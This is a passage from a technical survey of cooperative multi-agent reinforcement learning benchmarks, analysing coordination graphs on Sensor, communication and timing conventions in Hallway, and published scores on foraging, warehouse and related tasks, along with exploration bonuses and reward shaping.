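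The team trained on the complete graph scanned the same number of targets and earned the same return regardless of how many edges it kept. Its pairwise values contributed nothing useful, so the sensors were effectively acting on their individual values, as a VDN team would. In one recorded situation, adding edges made the team's choice worse because agent 14 stopped scanning target 2.

The team trained on a sparse graph improved as the researchers restored edges. The number of scanned targets rose faster than the return, which means the first edges helped the sensors find partners and later ones mostly stopped useless scans. When trained without the loss term that favours sparse graphs, the team earned less when it had few edges.

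Adding edges therefore did not hurt a team that had already learned good pairwise values. But when Wang and colleagues trained new teams with different numbers of edges, performance on Sensor rose and then fell as the graph became denser. They got their best results after dropping 90% of the edges, the largest share for any MACO task. The two experiments suggest that the extra edges cause harm during training.

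Wang and colleagues hypothesize about how a sparse graph can help. A single network estimates the payoffs of all 105 pairs, although only a few of them can scan the same target at once. With a complete graph, the network has to be accurate for nearly all pairs, which may exceed its capacity or require more experience than the team collects. With a sparse graph, errors about unconnected pairs don't affect the choice of actions. However, randomly chosen edges scored far below those chosen from the learned values.

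*Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs* gives a different explanation, that Max-Sum chooses worse joint actions as the number of agents grows. The researchers tested Max-Sum on 1,000 random problems per team size, using complete graphs of 2 to 18 agents with three actions per agent. Its accuracy fell steadily as the number of agents grew, even with 100 rounds of messages, whereas earlier work usually used fewer than ten. These errors can also damage training, because the team collects worse experience and computes its learning targets from suboptimal joint actions.

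On Sensor, their method, which uses only graphs without cycles, earned more than twice the return of the best existing method they tested. Those existing methods included the 2021 sparse graph, so a score of about 25 was probably well below what the task allows. Even a fixed line, which connects each sensor to the ones numbered just before and after it, did much better than the complete graph. The researchers explain that the numbering follows the array, so the line joins most of the neighbours that need to scan together.

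The line's success fits both explanations, because the line has no cycles and only 14 pairs to learn. The edge-removal experiment suggests that Max-Sum's errors were not the only problem with the trained complete-graph team, since cutting its graph down to a few edges did not improve its score. Errors during training could still have kept the team from learning useful pairwise values.

A complete graph also represents the reward poorly. Suppose three sensors can reach a target and the team earns 0, −1, 1 or 1.5, after charges, when zero, one, two or three of them scan. Individual and pairwise terms that match the first three numbers must be −1 for each scanning sensor and 3 for each scanning pair, which gives 6 for three sensors. With only two of the three possible edges, the prediction is 3. With eight sensors and every edge, it is 76, but the real value is 4. A trained network would fit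 all these values approximately, but a good fit becomes harder as the number of edges around a target grows.

The results of Kang and colleagues are consistent with this. They kept complete graphs, but their non-linear network can make the total fall again for larger groups, and their teams clearly outperformed ordinary complete graphs on the MACO tasks they tested. So density alone probably doesn't make a graph fail, although their comparison covers the whole suite and doesn't isolate the cause on Sensor. Gupta and colleagues left Sensor out of their 2025 experiments, so those results don't help decide between the explanations.

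### Cameras, obstacles and targets that hide

*MATE* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) is a larger coverage environment that uses cameras instead of fixed sensors. In the default version, four cameras watch eight targets, which carry cargo between four warehouses, and nine obstacles can hide the targets. Each camera can turn and zoom, but the area it sees stays constant, so a wider view has a shorter range. The cameras can send messages to the whole team or to a single partner, over several rounds within one step.

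The cameras' shared reward is the coverage rate, the fraction of targets that at least one camera detects at each step. Turning and zooming carry no penalty. The only drawback of following one target is losing sight of others, and a second camera on the same target adds nothing to the reward. Because a lone camera can succeed, the cameras avoid the trap in which a sensor learns not to scan because its partners seldom join. Even a camera that never moves earns some reward whenever a target crosses its view. The coordination problem is closer to Spread, where agents have to avoid covering the same place twice.

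Pan and colleagues trained cameras with MAPPO, independent PPO, QMIX and MADDPG (a policy-gradient method with a central critic) for 10 million steps and three runs each. The targets followed fixed, greedy rules. The best results came from a two-level design in which a learned policy made a choice every five steps and hand-written rules then controlled the camera. Adding messages to the two-level version of MAPPO hardly changed its results. The researchers think this is because the hand-written rules already determine much of what the cameras do. Messages helped more clearly when the researchers trained the targets against rule-based cameras.

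The targets can also learn at the same time as the cameras, with the cameras' reward set to the negative of the targets' reward. Because the two teams have opposing rewards, this version is no longer a Dec-POMDP, and a camera team's score depends on how good its opponents are. Cameras that train only against fixed targets may fail against new behaviour. In these experiments, camera and target policies that trained against changing opponents were harder to exploit than those that trained against fixed ones.

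## Hallway, where a group must arrive at the same moment

Agents in Hallway cannot see each other. Each one walks along its own corridor towards a shared goal, and the team earns its reward only if everyone steps onto the goal at the same moment. Under the published rules, a team can win every episode without sending a message, although several papers use the task to show that agents need to communicate. A low score therefore does not mean that the agents lacked information.

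### Two agents in two corridors

Wang and colleagues introduced Hallway in the NDQ paper, which also contains the three-sensor task. Two agents start at random positions on two chains of states leading to the same goal. At each step, an agent observes its own position and moves left towards the goal, moves right, or stays still. If both reach the goal at the same step, the team earns a reward of 10. If one arrives first, the episode ends without a reward. The maximum episode length is the length of the longer chain plus ten steps, or 14 steps for the two chains of length 4 in their experiment.

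To see how rarely a team succeeds by chance, take *k* agents that all stand one step from the goal. At every step, each enters with probability 1/3 and otherwise stays put. They all enter together with probability (1/3)^*k*. With probability (2/3)^*k* nobody enters and they can try again, and any other outcome loses the episode. The probability that they eventually succeed is therefore

$$\frac{(1/3)^k}{1-(2/3)^k} = \frac{1}{3^k-2^k}$$

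This is 1/5 for two agents, 1/19 for three, 1/65 for four and 1/665 for six.

Real episodes are harder because agents start at different distances from the goal and an agent acting at random sometimes moves away from it. The table gives the chance of winning when each agent chooses uniformly among the three actions, for chain lengths from three papers. The calculation assumes that an agent at the far end of its chain stays there if it tries to move right.

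| Chain lengths | Episodes won by acting at random |
|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 in 47 |
| 4, 6 and 10 | 1 in 3,200 |
| 4, 6, 8 and 10 | 1 in 100,000 |

Two agents that explore at random win often enough to learn from it. Four agents would need roughly 800,000 steps to win for the first time, so the versions with more agents also test how well a method explores when rewards are sparse.

### The signal that NDQ learned

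On the two chains of length 4, QMIX lost about half its games. NDQ, which adds learned messages to QMIX, won all of them, even when the researchers dropped 80% of the message bits. As in the three-sensor task, they dropped the bits closest to zero first, so the result means that the team didn't need most of the bits. It doesn't show that the team could cope with randomly lost messages.

Wang and colleagues describe an episode in which agent A starts four steps from the goal and agent B three. Both move left for two steps without communicating, which brings B next to the goal. B then sends A a bit with the value 5.24, above the threshold of 3 below which the agents send nothing. B stays there and repeats the bit until A is also next to the goal and sends a bit back. Then they move left together and win.

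The signal lets the team enter as soon as the slower agent is ready. Averaged over all starting positions, that is after 3.1 steps.

### Winning without messages

Wang and colleagues write in the MACO paper that fully decomposed methods, such as VDN and QMIX, cannot solve Hallway if the agents start at random positions, because no agent knows where the others are. *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation* (2023) states that good performance on Hallway requires frequent communication.

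The agents can solve the task without communicating by always entering the goal at a fixed step. With two agents on chains of length 4, that can be step 4. An agent that starts four steps away sets off immediately, one that starts three steps away waits one step, and one that starts next to the goal waits three. The team then wins every episode, whatever the starting positions. On chains of length 4, 6, 8 and 10, the same rule works with step 10, which is ten steps before the time limit.

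The convention works only if the chain lengths are the same in every episode, so that the agents can learn which step to aim for. The agents also need memory to count steps, because an agent that stays still keeps seeing the same position. Wang and colleagues trained QMIX with the PyMARL library's default networks, which contain a recurrent layer that carries information from one step to the next. Gupta and colleagues also used recurrent agents when they tested VDN and QMIX on MACO's version of Hallway. VDN and QMIX can represent the convention, because each agent only has to value staying put above moving until it is time to go. The missing information about the partner therefore doesn't explain why they fail.

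*Generalising Multi-Agent Cooperation through Task-Agnostic Communication* (2024) rejects the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge as a test of communication, partly because policies that observe only the agent's number and the time step can solve many of its maps. The Hallway convention requires slightly more information, since an agent must also know its own starting position.

In Hallway, the signal helps agents win faster. It shortens the average winning episode from 4 steps to 3.1 in the two-agent game, and a perfect signal would shorten it from 10 steps to 6.8 in the four-agent game with chains of 4, 6, 8 and 10. But Hallway penalizes time only through the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, the signal raises the return by less than 1% in the two-agent game and by about 3% in the four-agent game. If the designers wanted messages to affect the best possible score, they could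 add a penalty for each step. With a reward of 10 and a penalty of 1 per step, the signal would raise the return by 0.9 in the two-agent game and by 3.2 in the four-agent game.

### Why learners miss the convention

Entering at step 4 is one of several conventions two agents can settle on, and most of the others are worse. The table lists five of them for chains of length 4, with the share of episodes the agents win with each.

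| Step at which an agent enters if it starts 1, 2, 3 or 4 steps away | Episodes won |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (straight to the goal) | 25% |
| 2, 2, 3, 4 | 37.5% |
| 2, 2, 4, 4 | 50% |
| 3, 3, 3, 4 | 62.5% |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 100% |

With any discounting, neither agent can do better than any of these conventions by changing its behaviour alone. If the partner always goes straight to the goal, it arrives at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often. An agent wins a quarter of the time whichever of these steps it picks, so discounting makes the earliest one best. If the partner follows the fourth convention, it arrives at step 3 three times out of four, so an agent that waits until step 4 wins 25% of the time instead of 75%. As in the climbing game, the agents reach the best outcome only if both change at once.

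Early training also pushes the agents towards the worst convention. A partner that acts at random reaches the goal at step 1 in 8.3% of episodes, and at steps 2, 3 and 4 in 5.6%, 4.6% and 4.0%. An agent that starts next to the goal therefore wins about twice as often by entering immediately as by waiting until step 4. This is relative overgeneralisation, because waiting is the agent's part in the best joint plan but brings little reward while the partner still explores. Waiting next to the goal is also risky while the agent itself still explores, since one random move to the left ends the episode.

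QMIX reportedly lost about half its games, which matches the third convention in the table. Averaging five training runs that settled on different conventions could give the same figure, so the match is weak evidence at best. Either way, the agents did better than the 25% they would get by walking straight to the goal, so some of them had learned to wait.

Distributed Q-learning, which values an action by its best result so far, would not do better. For an agent that starts next to the goal, entering immediately has earned the full reward at least once, and the discount makes every later entry worth slightly less. The agents would all walk straight to the goal and win 25% of the time.

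Knowing the partner's position makes the task much easier to learn. An agent next to the goal that knows its partner is two steps away always loses by entering, so it soon learns to wait. When it knows the partner is also next to the goal, entering wins a third of the time even if the partner chooses at random, and waiting for a better moment wins less often. Each part of the good policy therefore improves an agent's results while its partner is still exploring, so the agents never have to change their policies at the same time. On this account, messages help in Hallway mainly because they remove the bad conventions that learners get stuck in.

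### Longer corridors and more agents

*Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation* tested several methods on three agents with chains of 4, 6 and 10. QMIX failed again. Three methods that learn which messages to send or attend to, including NDQ, scored low or failed. NDQ's compact signal, which was enough for two agents, evidently became harder to learn with a third. A team succeeded when every agent received a message from every other agent at every step. The paper attributes this to the lack of redundancy in Hallway, where each agent observes something that no other agent does.

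The paper's own method, MASIA, also succeeded. Its agents combine all the messages into a summary, and training favors summaries from which a network can reconstruct the state and predict future states. In a harder version with five agents in two groups, some training runs did not succeed within two million steps when the researchers removed both training objectives. This suggests that agents can need help learning to use messages even with full communication.

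*MUTE* (Zuo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether a trained team needs its messages. It first trains a team with unrestricted communication for two million steps, then trains a network to estimate how much the team's value would fall if the other agents did not receive a given message. The last phase shrinks the messages with low estimates, while another term in the training objective keeps the agents' action values close to what they were before. The method was tested on four-agent Hallway, which *M2I2* (2025) describes with chain lengths of 4, 6, 8 and 10, and on a grouped version with seven agents.

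Only MUTE and MASIA won every game in both versions. The other methods, including QMIX, MAPPO and four with restricted or selective communication, did not, even after four million training steps each. MUTE reduced communication by 99% in the four-agent version and by 90% in the grouped one.

Four agents that broadcast at every step of a 10-step episode send 40 messages, and a 99% reduction leaves an average of 0.4. If the reported reduction counts messages, most such episodes contain none, and the agents must be winning those by timing. That fits the account above, in which communication helps a team find a working policy that it can later follow with almost no messages.

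Another result in the same paper complicates this reading. Zuo and colleagues dropped between 10% and 100% of the messages during testing and measured the area under the win-rate curve. A team that relied only on timing would have kept winning at every dropout rate, for an area of at least 0.9. MUTE scored only 0.554 on four-agent Hallway, though the next best method scored 0.178 and MASIA 0.131. In the grouped version, MUTE scored 0.157 and MASIA 0.018. Either MUTE's agents still depend on messages to some extent, or their networks perform worse when an input they had in training is missing.

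Signaling readiness is unreliable when messages can get lost, because an agent that misses a message stays behind while the others enter. Suppose two agents are waiting next to the goal, each enters when it hears from the other, and each message has a 10% chance of being lost. They win 82% of the time. If four agents each have to hear from all three others at the same step, they win only 28% of the time. A convention about when to enter avoids this problem, which is a practical reason to prefer it even when agents can communicate.

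### Twelve agents in competing groups

MACO's version has twelve agents, one on each chain, divided into groups. A group whose members all reach the goal at the same step earns the team 1. If one member arrives before the others, the group earns nothing and leaves the game. If *n* > 1 groups try to enter the goal at the same step, they all stay where they are and the team loses 0.5*n*. The time limit is again the length of the longest chain plus ten.

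The team therefore loses 1 when two groups clash, as much as it earns when one group succeeds. By the break-even rule from Aloha, applied to groups instead of islands, a group with only one chance to enter should do so only if the other group enters less than a third of the time. Usually it can enter later, so it should be more cautious than that. Clashes can also repeat, because the groups stay in place and may try again. If two groups first clash when the agents with the longest walk arrive, and then clash at every remaining step, the team loses 11 in total, whereas a team that never enters loses nothing.

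Agents can solve this version without messages by staggering their groups' arrival times. If the longest chain has *L* states, the first group enters the goal at step *L*, the second at step *L* + 1, and so on. The time limit leaves room for eleven groups, and twelve agents can form at most six groups of two or more. Each agent needs to know its position, the step and its group. If all agents share one network, the input must include the agent's number or group, or all the groups would enter at step *L* and clash.

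The published rules don't specify whether a single agent trying to enter the goal counts as its whole group trying, and this greatly affects early training. Suppose two groups of six stand next to the goal and act at random. All six agents in a group try to enter together on only one step in 729 on average, so complete groups hardly ever clash. But at least one of the six tries to enter on 91% of steps. If one agent is enough to count as an attempt, the groups clash on 83% of steps, and each clash subtracts 1 from the reward but also keeps the groups from splitting up. Anyone who reimplements the task should check the code for this.

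### Scores on the grouped version

In the 2021 experiments, Wang and colleagues compared the same methods for choosing a coordination graph's edges on Hallway as on Sensor. The best possible score was 1.00. This is probably a win rate, because a team with several successful groups would earn a total reward above 1.

| Edges | Final score | Average over training |
|---|---|---|
| all pairs | 1.00 | 0.46–0.51 |
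| a random selection | 0.92–0.98 | 0.44–0.47 |
| pairs chosen from the learned values, by three rules | 0.96–1.00 | 0.29–0.54 |
| pairs chosen by attention to observations | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The ranges cover the three extra loss terms. All the graphs except the attention-based one solved the task by the end of training or came close, so their final scores differ little. The complete graph reached 1.00 with every loss term. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the groups being fixed and having more than two members, because they think dense graphs capture such relationships more easily. The complete graph has no clear lead in the averages over training, which measure how quickly a method learns.

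The shape of the reward may also help the complete graph. When a group is waiting next to the goal, the value is high if all members enter, low if only some do, because the group loses its reward, and high if none does, because they can try again. A sum of individual and pairwise terms can roughly follow this curve because it can be quadratic in the number of entering agents. A sum of individual values alone, as in VDN, cannot be high at both ends and low in the middle. In Sensor, by contrast, pairwise terms overestimated the value of large groups.

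The near-zero score of the attention-based graph, which did best on Disperse, is harder to explain. Poorly chosen edges are probably not the whole explanation, because randomly chosen edges scored at least 0.92. The attention-based version also multiplies each pairwise value by an attention weight, and the weights sum to 1 over all pairs. Before the team has won any rewards, the network has no signal about which weights are useful, and small weights on the pairs that matter would weaken the terms that coordinate a group. Attention could also settle on the same unhelpful pairs at every step. The published scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

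In 2025, Gupta and colleagues also ran their nine methods on Hallway. VDN and QMIX failed to learn useful policies, and the others reached these win rates:

| Method | Wins | Episodes to peak | Hours to peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep meta coordination graph | 99% | 300,000 | 30 |
| Deep coordination graph | 98% | 325,000 | 14 |
| Implicit coordination graph, with QMIX | 82% | 450,000 | 3 |
| Non-linear coordination graph | 65% | 450,000 | 5 |
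| Context-aware sparse graph | 5% | 450,000 | 5 |
| GACG (learned groups of agents) | 2% | 450,000 | 3 |
| VAST (values for sub-teams) | 0% | 450,000 | 2 |

The plain deep coordination graph did almost as well as the new method in less than half the time, so the Hallway results give little reason to prefer the more complex one. Agents using the implicit coordination graph share observations but have no pairwise values. They caught nothing in Pursuit but won 82% of their games in Hallway, where plain QMIX failed. Sharing observations therefore accounted for most of the improvement over QMIX, although a team could win without it. GACG's agents also exchange information but won only 2% of their games, so sharing information isn't always enough.

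The 5% for the context-aware sparse graph contradicts the 2021 results, in which every value-based rule for choosing edges scored at least 0.96. The untuned edge threshold that may have hurt this method on Gather and Pursuit could matter here too, since Wang and colleagues got their best results on Hallway by removing half the edges. But if random edges can score above 0.9, the threshold could explain the gap only if the number of edges matters far more than which edges are chosen. Differences in implementation or training settings seem at least as likely to be the cause. Until someone finds it, neither figure reliably measures what the method can do on this task.

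## Sparse rewards for joint success in foraging and warehouse tasks

In Hallway, a team receives no reward until a whole group reaches the goal together. Level-Based Foraging and the multi-robot warehouse also reward only completed tasks, but their maps are larger and each reward requires a longer sequence of correct actions.

Designers withhold partial credit because rewarding progress can reveal how to cooperate. Suppose three robots have to lift a heavy item together, and each earns a small reward for reaching it. Each robot learns to go to the item whatever its partners do, so the three meet there without learning anything about one another. A high score would show that the robots can follow the designer's directions. If they are rewarded only for the lift, they have to discover for themselves that they must meet.

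With sparse rewards, the team keeps moving at random until its first success, because every return is 0 and a learner changes its behaviour only when some actions lead to higher returns than others. A method that would coordinate perfectly after ten successes gets the same score as one that never could, if neither reaches a first success. A score of 0 on a sparse task is therefore weak evidence about a method's ability to coordinate.

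### Level-Based Foraging

Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, released both environments as open-source software. In Level-Based Foraging, agents collect food items scattered over a grid, and every agent and item has a level. At each step an agent moves one cell, stays still, or tries to load an item next to it. Loading succeeds if the combined levels of the agents loading the item at least equal the item's level, so agents of levels 1 and 2 can collect a level-3 item together but not alone. A failed attempt is not penalized, so agents don't learn to avoid loading the way they can learn to avoid attacking in Pursuit after lone attacks. The main difficulty is finding the joint action.

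When a group loads an item, agent *i* contributes

$$r_i = \frac{\text{item level}\times\text{level of agent } i}{\text{sum of all item levels}\times\text{sum of the loading agents' levels}}$$

In the cooperative version, all agents receive the same reward, and the return is the share of the food collected, weighted by level. A team that collects everything therefore gets a return of 1. If the grid holds items of levels 3 and 1, collecting the level-3 item gives the team 0.75.

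The task names encode the settings. In 2s-10x10-3p-3f, three players look for three food items on a 10 by 10 grid, and each sees only two squares in every direction. Without the "2s", they see the whole grid. The ending "c" or "coop" means forced cooperation. Papoudakis and colleagues define this as every item needing all the agents, and recommend it for at most four agents. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a different rule, in which an item's level equals the sum of the three lowest agent levels. The rules agree for two or three agents but not for larger teams. If six agents have levels 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, every item has level 3, and two agents can load it. An agent of level 3 could load it alone, although the paper states that no agent can load an item alone.

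Three agents that stand next to the same item and act at random will all load it at the same step once in 216 tries on average, and before that they must all reach it. None of the algorithms that Papoudakis and colleagues tested learned foraging with forced cooperation and three or more agents.

### The robot warehouse

In the warehouse task, robots fetch requested shelves. A robot can turn left or right, drive forward, or load or unload a shelf. To earn a reward of 1, it has to reach a requested shelf, load it and carry it to a goal at the bottom of the map. It then has to put the shelf down in an empty storage place before it can fetch another. Empty robots can drive underneath shelves, but loaded ones have to use the aisles. Each robot sees only the 3 by 3 square around it, and an episode lasts 500 steps.

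A name such as tiny-4ag-hard gives the size of the warehouse, the number of robots and the difficulty. By default there are as many requested shelves as robots. The "hard" setting halves the number of requested shelves, so a shelf picked at random is half as likely to be one that was requested.

One robot can complete a delivery by itself, so the reward is sparse but does not require joint success. The robots still need to coordinate because two of them may go for the same shelf or block each other in an aisle. When several robots try to enter the same cell, the original environment lets one of them move, chosen to keep traffic flowing. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a newer implementation that ends the episode at the first collision. An early collision then forfeits every later delivery, so scores from the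 two versions are not comparable. Returns also don't show how the robots got in each other's way, which is why *Coordination Matters* (2026) counts cancelled movements as well.

### Nine algorithms in 2020

Papoudakis and colleagues compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks, including seven foraging and three warehouse tasks. They tuned every algorithm on one task per environment. The table gives the best average return over five runs for seven of the nine. IQL (independent Q-learning), IA2C and IPPO are independent learners. MAA2C and MAPPO add a central critic to IA2C and IPPO, and VDN and QMIX use value decomposition. IA2C and MAA2C are based on A2C, which resembles PPO without the limit on the size of each update.

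| Task | IQL | IA2C | IPPO | MAA2C | MAPPO | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging 8x8-2p-2f-c | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Foraging 10x10-3p-3f | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Foraging 15x15-3p-5f | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Foraging 15x15-4p-5f | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Warehouse, tiny, 2 robots | 0.28 | 8.18 | 20.22 | 8.38 | 21.16 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
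| Warehouse, tiny, 4 robots | 0.72 | 26.34 | 31.82 | 32.50 | 49.42 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Warehouse, small, 4 robots | 0.14 | 6.54 | 19.78 | 10.30 | 27.00 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

MADDPG and COMA (a method whose central critic compares an agent's action with its alternatives) never exceeded 0.70 in foraging or 1.2 deliveries in the warehouse.

Independent learners did about as well as centralised ones in the foraging tasks, with IA2C matching MAA2C on almost all of them. One would expect this when every agent sees the whole grid, because the central critic then adds little. Papoudakis and colleagues also point out that an agent can do well by walking to the nearest food and trying to load it until it is gone. Policy-gradient and value-based methods differed in performance only on the large grids, where rewards are rarer.

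The warehouse results are better evidence of coordination. IPPO and MAPPO differ only in what the critic sees during training. On the tiny map, they delivered nearly the same amount with two robots, but MAPPO delivered 55% more than IPPO with four. Papoudakis and colleagues explain that four robots get stuck in the narrow passages, while two rarely do.

The near-zero scores of IQL, VDN and QMIX are harder to interpret. Because these methods reuse old data, Papoudakis and colleagues trained them for a tenth as many steps as the others, 4 million instead of 40 million in the warehouse. They concluded that value decomposition needs denser rewards, but the shorter training could also explain the low scores.

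*MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025) found the opposite ranking. QMIX reached 3.25 with two robots on the tiny map after 20 to 30 million steps, while IPPO reached 0.38 after 5 million and a plainer version reached 0.13 after 20 million. The paper attributes a substantial advantage to value decomposition, but IPPO teams had earned about 20 on the same kind of task in 2020. The paper also reports that default settings produced no learning after 2 million steps, which suggests a simpler explanation, that the ranking depended on tuning and training time.

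### Eleven algorithms in 2025

Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, argue that popular suites overstate progress. Researchers mostly report results on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge and a simulated football game, where a learning team plays scripted opponents. Papadopoulos and colleagues instead ran eleven algorithms on tasks without opponents, including harder versions of foraging, the warehouse and Spread. They gave every algorithm 10 million steps in foraging and 40 million in the warehouse.

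They also included PressurePlate, a grid divided into a row of locked rooms. Each agent has its own plate, and a door stays open only while the assigned agent stands on the plate in front of it. One agent therefore stays behind in each room so the others can move on towards a treasure chest.

The table shows seven of the algorithms. QPLEX is a more flexible relative of QMIX, HAPPO trains a separate PPO policy for each agent, and MAT-DEC uses a transformer network. CDS rewards agents for behaving differently from one another while they share useful experience.

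| Task | QMIX | QPLEX | MAA2C | MAPPO | HAPPO | MAT-DEC | CDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging 2s-8x8-3p-2f | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Foraging 2s-9x9-3p-2f | 0 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Foraging 4s-11x11-3p-2f | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Foraging 7s-30x30-7p-4f | 0.06 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Warehouse tiny-2ag-hard | 0 | 0.61 | 2.25 | 2.91 | 1.46 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
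| Warehouse tiny-4ag-hard | 0 | 11.73 | 6.87 | 17.10 | 24.07 | 27.85 | 27.37 |
| Warehouse small-4ag-hard | 0.01 | 0.94 | 1.38 | 4.14 | 9.69 | 0 | 4.11 |
| PressurePlate, 4 agents | −211 | −652 | −282 | −136 | −259 | −877 | −1,926 |
| PressurePlate, 6 agents | −3,462 | −5,184 | −547 | −494 | −585 | −2,931 | −8,068 |
| Spread, 4 agents | −1,278 | −767 | −1,190 | −971 | −1,033 | −1,067 | −809 |
| Spread, 8 agents | −6,414 | −13,260 | −5,962 | −5,926 | −6,940 | −6,843 | −6,251 |

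The first two rows show how a sparse reward can hide a method's abilities. The second grid has 17 more cells than the first, with the same number of agents and items, and QMIX fell from 0.94 to 0. Its agents can evidently load items together, so they more likely failed because they met at the same item too rarely to learn from it.

The averages also mix runs that found the reward with runs that did not, so a mean can mostly reflect how often a method finds the reward at all. QPLEX scores 0.60 on the 9 by 9 grid with a spread of 0.49. These match the mean and standard deviation of three runs that scored 1 and two that scored 0. MAT-DEC's 6.00 on the smallest warehouse task has a spread of 8.49, which fits three runs that scored 18, 0 and 0, although the paper reports five runs per task.

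PressurePlate probably has a dense reward, although Papadopoulos and colleagues call it sparse. *Multi-Agent Learning Environments*, an overview by the group behind the foraging and warehouse environments, describes a reward at every step that depends on each agent's distance from its own plate, and the large negative returns fit that description. This reward guides each agent to the spot where the team needs it, which a sparse reward would not do.

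Some of the results support the argument about popular suites. Three methods with special exploration techniques, EOI, EMC and MASER, had done well in StarCraft or football but mostly trailed MAA2C and MAPPO here. EMC also took an average of 19 days to train on a warehouse task, compared with nine hours for MAA2C. The warehouse results are evidence against the argument, since HAPPO, MAT-DEC and CDS beat MAPPO, which had done best in 2020, on the four-robot tiny map.

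The researchers also took each newer method's settings from its original paper and did little tuning, because preliminary runs had shown no significant differences. Some of the failures may still be due to the settings. None of the eleven methods is a plain independent learner such as IPPO, so the comparison cannot show whether these tasks need centralised training.

Wu, Zheng and Xiong (2026) found the same pattern in foraging in *LLM-ALSO*. With the sparse reward alone, MAPPO collected all the food on four small tasks and 0.75 of it on 15x15-3p-4f. QMIX collected 0.05 there, but it trained for about a fifth as many steps.

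### Sharing experience

One remedy makes better use of each success. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train each agent on its partners' experience as well as its own. Agent *i* minimises

$$-\log\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)\,A_i \;-\; \lambda\sum_{k\neq i}\frac{\pi_i(a_k\mid o_k)}{\pi_k(a_k\mid o_k)}\,\log\pi_i(a_k\mid o_k)\,A_k$$

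Here π is a policy, *o* an observation, and *A* how much better the outcome was than agent *i*'s critic predicted. The fraction corrects for another policy having chosen the action. If agent *k* chose it with probability 0.5 and agent *i* would have chosen it with probability 0.1, the experience is weighted by one fifth. The constant λ, set to 1, sets the overall weight of the partners' experience.

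On the hardest warehouse task, agents that learned from each other's data got about 70% more reward than independent agents and about 160% more than a team with a single shared policy. The shared policy also learned from everyone's data, so the extra data alone does not explain the gain. Christianos and colleagues suggest that separate policies explore more diversely. In a sparse version of the StarCraft task, where the reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a defeat, the agents that shared data learned only to run away, much as Pursuit teams learned never to attack.

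Sharing experience gives away no information about the solution, but it assumes that what is good for one agent is good for the others. In PressurePlate, an agent that learned from a partner standing on the partner's assigned plate might stop there instead of at its own. Sharing also does little to help a team reach its first success, because a team that has never received a reward has no successful experience to share.

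### Exploration bonuses

A bonus for novelty gives agents something to learn from before the first success. Usually, each agent's private bonus *b* is added to the team reward *r* with weight β, giving *r* + β*b*. According to *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), nearly all such methods use one fixed β for every agent throughout training. In a count-based version, an agent that has already seen an observation *N* times receives a bonus of 1/√(*N* + 1) the next time it sees it, so the bonus is 1 for the first sighting and 0.1 for the hundredth.

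An intrinsic bonus of this kind contains no information about the solution, but it may reward the wrong behavior. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) shows that an agent can collect more of this bonus by watching a display of random labels than by inspecting its surroundings. In a team, partners that still act at random may distract an agent in a similar way.

If each agent earns a novelty bonus only for cells it has not visited itself, the bonus can also run out long before the team has tried loading together. On an 8 by 8 grid, an agent has only 64 cells to visit, while three agents can be arranged in 249,984 ways.

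Adding a novelty bonus to the team's reward can also pull agents away from a task they have learned. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) therefore maximise novelty only while the team's return is at least that of an earlier policy. For each action, they compare its estimated advantage for the task with the amount by which the agent's novelty exceeds a budget, and train on whichever is smaller. They raise the budgets only after episodes whose return beats a running reference.

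The method outperformed strong baselines on StarCraft-like battles, particle-world tasks and simulated robot tasks. Those experiments did not include foraging or the warehouse, where the update rules suggest it could stall. If no episode has earned a reward, none can exceed the reference, so the budgets never rise. The method therefore seems better at preserving cooperation that agents have already learned than at helping them discover it.

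According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, EMC and MASER performed poorly in 2025 because both derive their exploration signals from learned values, which are misleading while rewards are almost always 0.

### Reward shaping

Shaping adds rewards for progress during training and scores the team on the original reward. A careless version can change what the best policy is. If an agent earned 0.1 for every step beside an item, waiting there for a 50-step episode would bring 5, while collecting all the food brings 1. Potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, avoids this. The designer gives every state *s* a potential Φ(*s*), and a move from *s* to *s′* earns

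$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the potential is 0.1 for each agent beside an item and γ is 1, stepping up to the item earns 0.1, staying there earns nothing, and leaving costs 0.1. Over an episode of *T* steps the terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final potential is 0, only the starting state matters, so the shaping cannot change which policy is best.

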